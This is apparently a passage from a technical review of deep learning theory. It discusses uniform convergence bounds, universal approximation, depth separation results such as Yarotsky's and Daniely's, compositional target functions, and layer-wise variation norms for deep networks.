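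Others have tried to repair uniform convergence. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies it to a simpler substitute for the trained function and separately bounds the difference between the two. In linear regression, for instance, the substitute is the function the same method would have learned from noise-free labels. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) keeps the trained function but restricts the class to functions that have a small norm and fit the data exactly. In its linear example, a bound that uses only the norm cannot show that any learning occurs, but one that uses both conditions can. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends this to more general linear problems with Gaussian data but does not resolve the case of deep networks.

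The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a whole class of problems and still fail to explain how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. A norm bound alone is probably too crude to predict the errors of networks trained without weight decay, and the successful fixes all add information about the data or the fit.

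### What can approximation theory explain?

A forum essay, *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, argues that universal approximation theorems explain very little, because polynomials and lookup tables can also approximate anything. Useful guarantees need assumptions about the target. The title alludes to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. The essay considers it a minor restriction to study only realistic targets, and names two realistic properties: smoothness and, for deep networks, a structure of successive subtasks.

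The measurements support the main claim. Assuming only that the target is Lipschitz in 784 dimensions leads to the prediction that learning from digits is hopeless, while assuming about 15 dimensions and three derivatives gives roughly the right exponent. Petrini and colleagues also found that the same network can do better or worse than a kernel depending on the target, which fits the essay's view that one cannot separate what is special about networks from what is special about targets.

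Other parts of the essay are less accurate. It treats Barron's constant as exponential in the input dimension d. This is true for some targets, but for a Gaussian his constant for sigmoidal neurons is at most √d. The essay also likens shallow networks to interpolated lookup tables, which is fair for worst-case Lipschitz targets, where both error rates have the same exponent. But a lookup table, unlike a network, cannot adapt to a target that varies in only one direction.

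The essay also claims that the assumptions behind efficient approximation improve generalisation. The constant function on a sphere is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim. It is as smooth as a function can be and has a small norm, but the method that minimises that norm learns it more slowly than a kernel method does.

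## Do more hidden layers change the rates?

The function | |x|² − ¼ | has infinite variation norm in two or more dimensions, but a network with two hidden layers can easily compute it in two steps, first |x|² and then the distance from ¼. Extra layers help greatly with functions like this, but they don't remove the curse of dimensionality for Lipschitz functions in general.

### What depth cannot do

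With p adjustable weights and a fixed number of layers, the worst-case error for Lipschitz functions is of order p^(−1/d), up to logarithms. Yarotsky (2018) proves in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* that very deep networks improve this to p^(−2/d), and that no ReLU network achieves a faster rate. Halving the error then takes 32 times as many weights at d = 10, instead of 1,024 times, and about 10^15 times as many at d = 100.

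Yarotsky's construction starts with a grid of about p coarse cells and records the function's value at each grid point. It then divides each coarse cell into about p finer ones. Between neighbouring fine grid points, the rounded correction to the coarse approximation goes down one step, stays level or goes up one step, so a single digit (0, 1 or 2) can record the change. One weight stores all the digits for a coarse cell as a number in base 3. To read them, the network multiplies this number by 3, takes the integer part as the next digit, subtracts it and repeats. Each digit takes a few layers to read, so the depth has to grow almost in proportion to p.

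Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, extend the doubled exponent to targets of any smoothness β, where it becomes 2β/d. They also calculate how much information each weight holds. For a Lipschitz target with d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, a network of moderate depth needs 10^10 weights with a few digits each. The deepest networks need 100,000 weights with about 100,000 digits each, so the total amount of information is about the same.

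Nagler gives (N²L² log N)^(−β/d) as the exact rate for networks of any width N and depth L. The weights in his networks are bounded in size but still need about L log N bits each.

Depth does not change the minimax rate for learning from noisy data either. Networks with one hidden layer reach that rate, up to logarithms, when β is below (d + 3)/2. Above this threshold, their guarantees stop improving as β grows, while Nagler's deep networks still reach the minimax rate. For β = 13 and d = 10, halving the squared error takes 2.6 times as many examples with the deep networks and 3.4 times as many under the guarantee for one hidden layer.

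### A function that needs a second hidden layer

For some individual functions, the difference is exponential in d. Amit Daniely gave a simple example in 2017. Split an input of dimension d = 100 into two vectors x and y with 50 entries each, both of length 1 and uniformly distributed. The target is

f(x, y) = sin(125,000π x·y),

where 125,000 is 50³.

Two hidden layers can approximate f by computing x·y first. Since both vectors have length 1,

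x·y = ½[(x₁ + y₁)² + … + (x₅₀ + y₅₀)²] − 1.

Each square is a function of one number, and 20,000 neurons approximate it closely with joined line segments. The first hidden layer therefore needs about a million neurons. The second layer approximates the sine the same way, with about 900,000 neurons. The total error is at most about 0.2 at every input.

To see why one hidden layer fails, split functions into spherical harmonics, as in Bach's analysis. Let Y₁, …, Y_N be the independent harmonics of degree k, scaled to have mean square 1. The degree-k part of any function of x·y is a multiple of

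Y₁(x)Y₁(y) + Y₂(x)Y₂(y) + … + Y_N(x)Y_N(y).

A neuron max(w·x + w′·y + b, 0) depends on x only through w·x and on y only through w′·y, so its corresponding part is a single product A(x)B(y). The sum behaves like the N×N identity matrix and the product like a rank-one matrix, so their correlation is at most 1/√N.

The target has a large part of high degree. As x·y goes from −1 to 1, the sine changes sign about 250,000 times, but a polynomial of degree 1,000 can do so at most 1,000 times. No such polynomial comes within a root-mean-square distance of about ½ of the target, so the part of f above degree 1,000 has at least this size. At these degrees N is at least 5 × 10^83. Since a neuron's output is at most √3 here, a network with norm budget δ has a root-mean-square error of at least about

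½ − √3 δ/√N.

An error of ¼ therefore requires a norm of about 10^41. Even with output weights of up to a billion, this takes 10^32 neurons, compared with about 2 million for two hidden layers.

This argument bounds the norm directly, but most separation results count neurons. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) explains how to convert a separation in neuron count into a separation in norm. The sampling bound implies that a target that needs exponentially many neurons in one hidden layer also needs a very large norm, whereas a small network with three layers of moderately sized weights has a small norm, as defined for networks of that depth.

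### When the separation disappears

Daniely's target oscillates faster as d grows, and some such growth is necessary for a depth separation at fixed error. *Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) considers deep networks on a ball of fixed radius, with weights that stay bounded as d grows. It proves that, for any fixed error, one hidden layer can approximate these networks with a number of neurons polynomial in d. The power of d may increase as the permitted error shrinks, so very accurate approximation can still require many neurons.

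They also prove a separation for a broader class of rapidly oscillating functions than in earlier examples, including functions that are neither radial nor dependent on only one variable. Their lower bound allows weights of any size but requires heavy-tailed inputs, so that very large inputs are fairly common. They describe the radial and one-dimensional targets of earlier work as unusual in practice. Separation results prove that a second hidden layer can be essential, but they therefore give little evidence about how often it is.

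Depth can also improve the rate for a whole class of rough functions. Liao and colleagues study functions that satisfy Barron's Fourier condition of order k, where k may be well below 1. With L hidden layers of N neurons each, the root-mean-square error is of order N^(−kL) when kL ≤ ½, and the constant does not grow with d. For k = 1/8, halving the error takes 256 times as many neurons per layer with one hidden layer, but only four times as many with four layers. Their lower bound nearly matches this rate.

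### Targets built in steps

Suppose a target function has 64 inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the 32 results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. This takes 63 steps, each a function of two variables. If the steps are Lipschitz, about 100 neurons can approximate each one to within 0.1, ignoring constants, so 6,300 neurons are enough for the whole calculation. A general Lipschitz function of 64 variables would need about 10^64 neurons. Errors from early steps pass through later ones, but each Lipschitz step magnifies them by at most a constant factor.

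Tomaso Poggio and co-authors analysed such targets in 2017. Bauer and Kohler proved a corresponding result for learning from data in 2019, and Schmidt-Hieber did so for ReLU networks in 2020. The rate depends on the hardest step, meaning the one with the largest ratio r of variables to derivatives. The squared error is of order

n^(−2/(2+r)),

up to logarithms. In the example r = 2, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. For a general Lipschitz function of 64 variables, it takes about 9 billion times as many. In general no method can do better, because even a learner who knew all the other steps would still have to learn the hardest one.

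These results apply to networks with a limited size or number of nonzero weights. For very wide networks, limiting a norm would be more natural.

### The variation norm, layer by layer

Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, treat a deep network as a chain of L networks f₁, …, f_L with one hidden layer each, and apply the variation norm to each one separately. The hidden layers may be infinitely wide, but each f_ℓ passes only d_ℓ numbers to the next network. An ordinary deep network can be written this way by factoring each of its middle weight matrices into two, in which case d_ℓ is the rank of the matrix.

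Let Λ_ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of part ℓ. The complexity of the whole network is

R = Λ₁Λ₂…Λ_L × Σ (γ₁(f_ℓ)/Λ_ℓ) √(d_ℓ + d_(ℓ−1)),

where the sum runs over all parts. Each term multiplies the variation norm of one part by the Lipschitz constants of all the others. Earlier parts can stretch the inputs that this part receives, and later parts can magnify its errors. If the network fits the training data well, its expected squared error is at most of order R/√n for bounded inputs and outputs.

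In R, the variation norms of the parts are added, not multiplied. For five parts, each with norm 100, Lipschitz constant 1, three inputs and three outputs, R is about 1,200, while the product of the norms is 10^10. The difference matters because a function's variation norm can be far larger than its Lipschitz constant, as with a fine zigzag whose slopes alternate between 1 and −1.

For | |x|² − ¼ |, both steps have finite norm. The norm of |x|² is at most of order d, so R is at most of order d^(3/2), and the bound on the squared error falls like n^(−1/2).

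Jacot and colleagues also allow steps of infinite norm. Suppose each step ℓ has β_ℓ square-integrable derivatives and a bounded Lipschitz constant. Let r be the largest value of (d_(ℓ−1) + 3)/β_ℓ over all steps, or 2 if that is larger, where d_(ℓ−1) is now the number of inputs to step ℓ. If training minimises the training loss plus a suitable multiple of R, the squared error is of order n^(−2/(2+r)). The extra 3 comes from Bach's approximation rates, which their proof uses.

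Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, so the paper also analyses a penalty that replaces them with upper bounds based on the weight matrices. Under this penalty, the amounts by which the r_ℓ exceed 2 add up. With ten steps of r_ℓ = 3, halving the error takes 128 times as many examples, compared with about six times as many under R.

### Predicted and measured learning curves

To test the theory, Jacot and colleagues generated random targets h(g(x)), where g maps 15 numbers to 3 and h maps those 3 to 20. They varied the smoothness of both g and h. When g had eight derivatives and h had two, the theorem gives an error of order n^(−0.4), where n is the number of training examples. Treating the target as a single function of 15 variables with two derivatives gives only n^(−0.21). Halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples at the first rate and about 27 times as many at the second.

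Deep networks learned faster than kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer on some of these tasks. The theory predicts the largest advantage when h is rough, because a deep network can learn h in 3 dimensions instead of 15. The measured exponents agreed best with a formula that omits the extra 3 but never exceeds ½. Jacot and colleagues chose this formula after seeing the results, and the measurements were too noisy to show that it is correct.

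In Jacot and colleagues' experiments, the bound was about 10 million times too large, but it fell at roughly the same rate as the test error. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, by contrast, norm-based bounds for deep networks could grow with the number of training examples while the error fell. One likely reason for the difference is that Jacot and colleagues used weight decay. They advise training until the norm of the weights has settled, because the random initial weights otherwise inflate the bound.

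Their training did not penalise R. They suggest that large step sizes kept the Lipschitz constants small, but the theorem does not cover this. The theorem also assumes infinite width and a global minimum, which is NP-hard to find even with one hidden layer.

### Why deep networks have no such norm yet

A function's variation norm is, up to scaling, the smallest weight decay penalty of any network that produces the function. It also determines how well networks approximate the function and how many examples they need to learn it. R does not determine all three quantities, because it describes a particular chain of parts and one function can have many such chains.

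An obvious candidate for a norm for deep networks is the smallest weight decay penalty over all deep networks that represent a given function. Parhi notes that nobody knows which functions have a small penalty. With more than one hidden layer, this penalty may not define a norm, because neurons in later layers share the weights of earlier ones.

The problem appears even in networks without activation functions, which compute only linear maps. The natural measure of a map's size is the smallest possible product of the sizes of the weight matrices that compute it. The maps (x₁, x₂) → (x₁, 0) and (x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂) both have size 1. Their sum has size 2 with two weight matrices, but 2√2 (about 2.8) with three. The three-matrix measure is therefore not a norm, because under a norm a sum is never larger than the sizes of its parts added together. The sum is larger here because the two maps share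 no intermediate numbers. Two maps that use the same intermediate number can share earlier weights, which makes their sum smaller.

One can restore the norm property by ignoring the sharing, treating every function max(g, 0), with g of variation norm at most 1, as a neuron and taking weighted sums of these. But the resulting norm no longer equals the weight decay penalty, so it doesn't describe which functions have a small penalty.

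The limit of infinite depth is better understood for piecewise linear functions. In that limit, their representation cost, suitably scaled, lies between two notions of rank that count how many numbers a network must pass from one layer to the next. Jacot conjectures that it equals the larger rank, which is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can be computed. For functions with a single output, both ranks equal 1 unless the function is constant. The limit is therefore the same for a single neuron and a rapidly oscillating zigzag, so it cannot be used to predict which of them takes more neurons or examples.

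The pyramid max(½ − |x₁| − |x₂|, 0) has infinite variation norm, but a network with two hidden layers represents it exactly with five neurons. Four compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and the fifth computes the result. Parhi lists two open problems: which functions have finite norm at a given depth, and whether this class stops growing once the network is deep enough.
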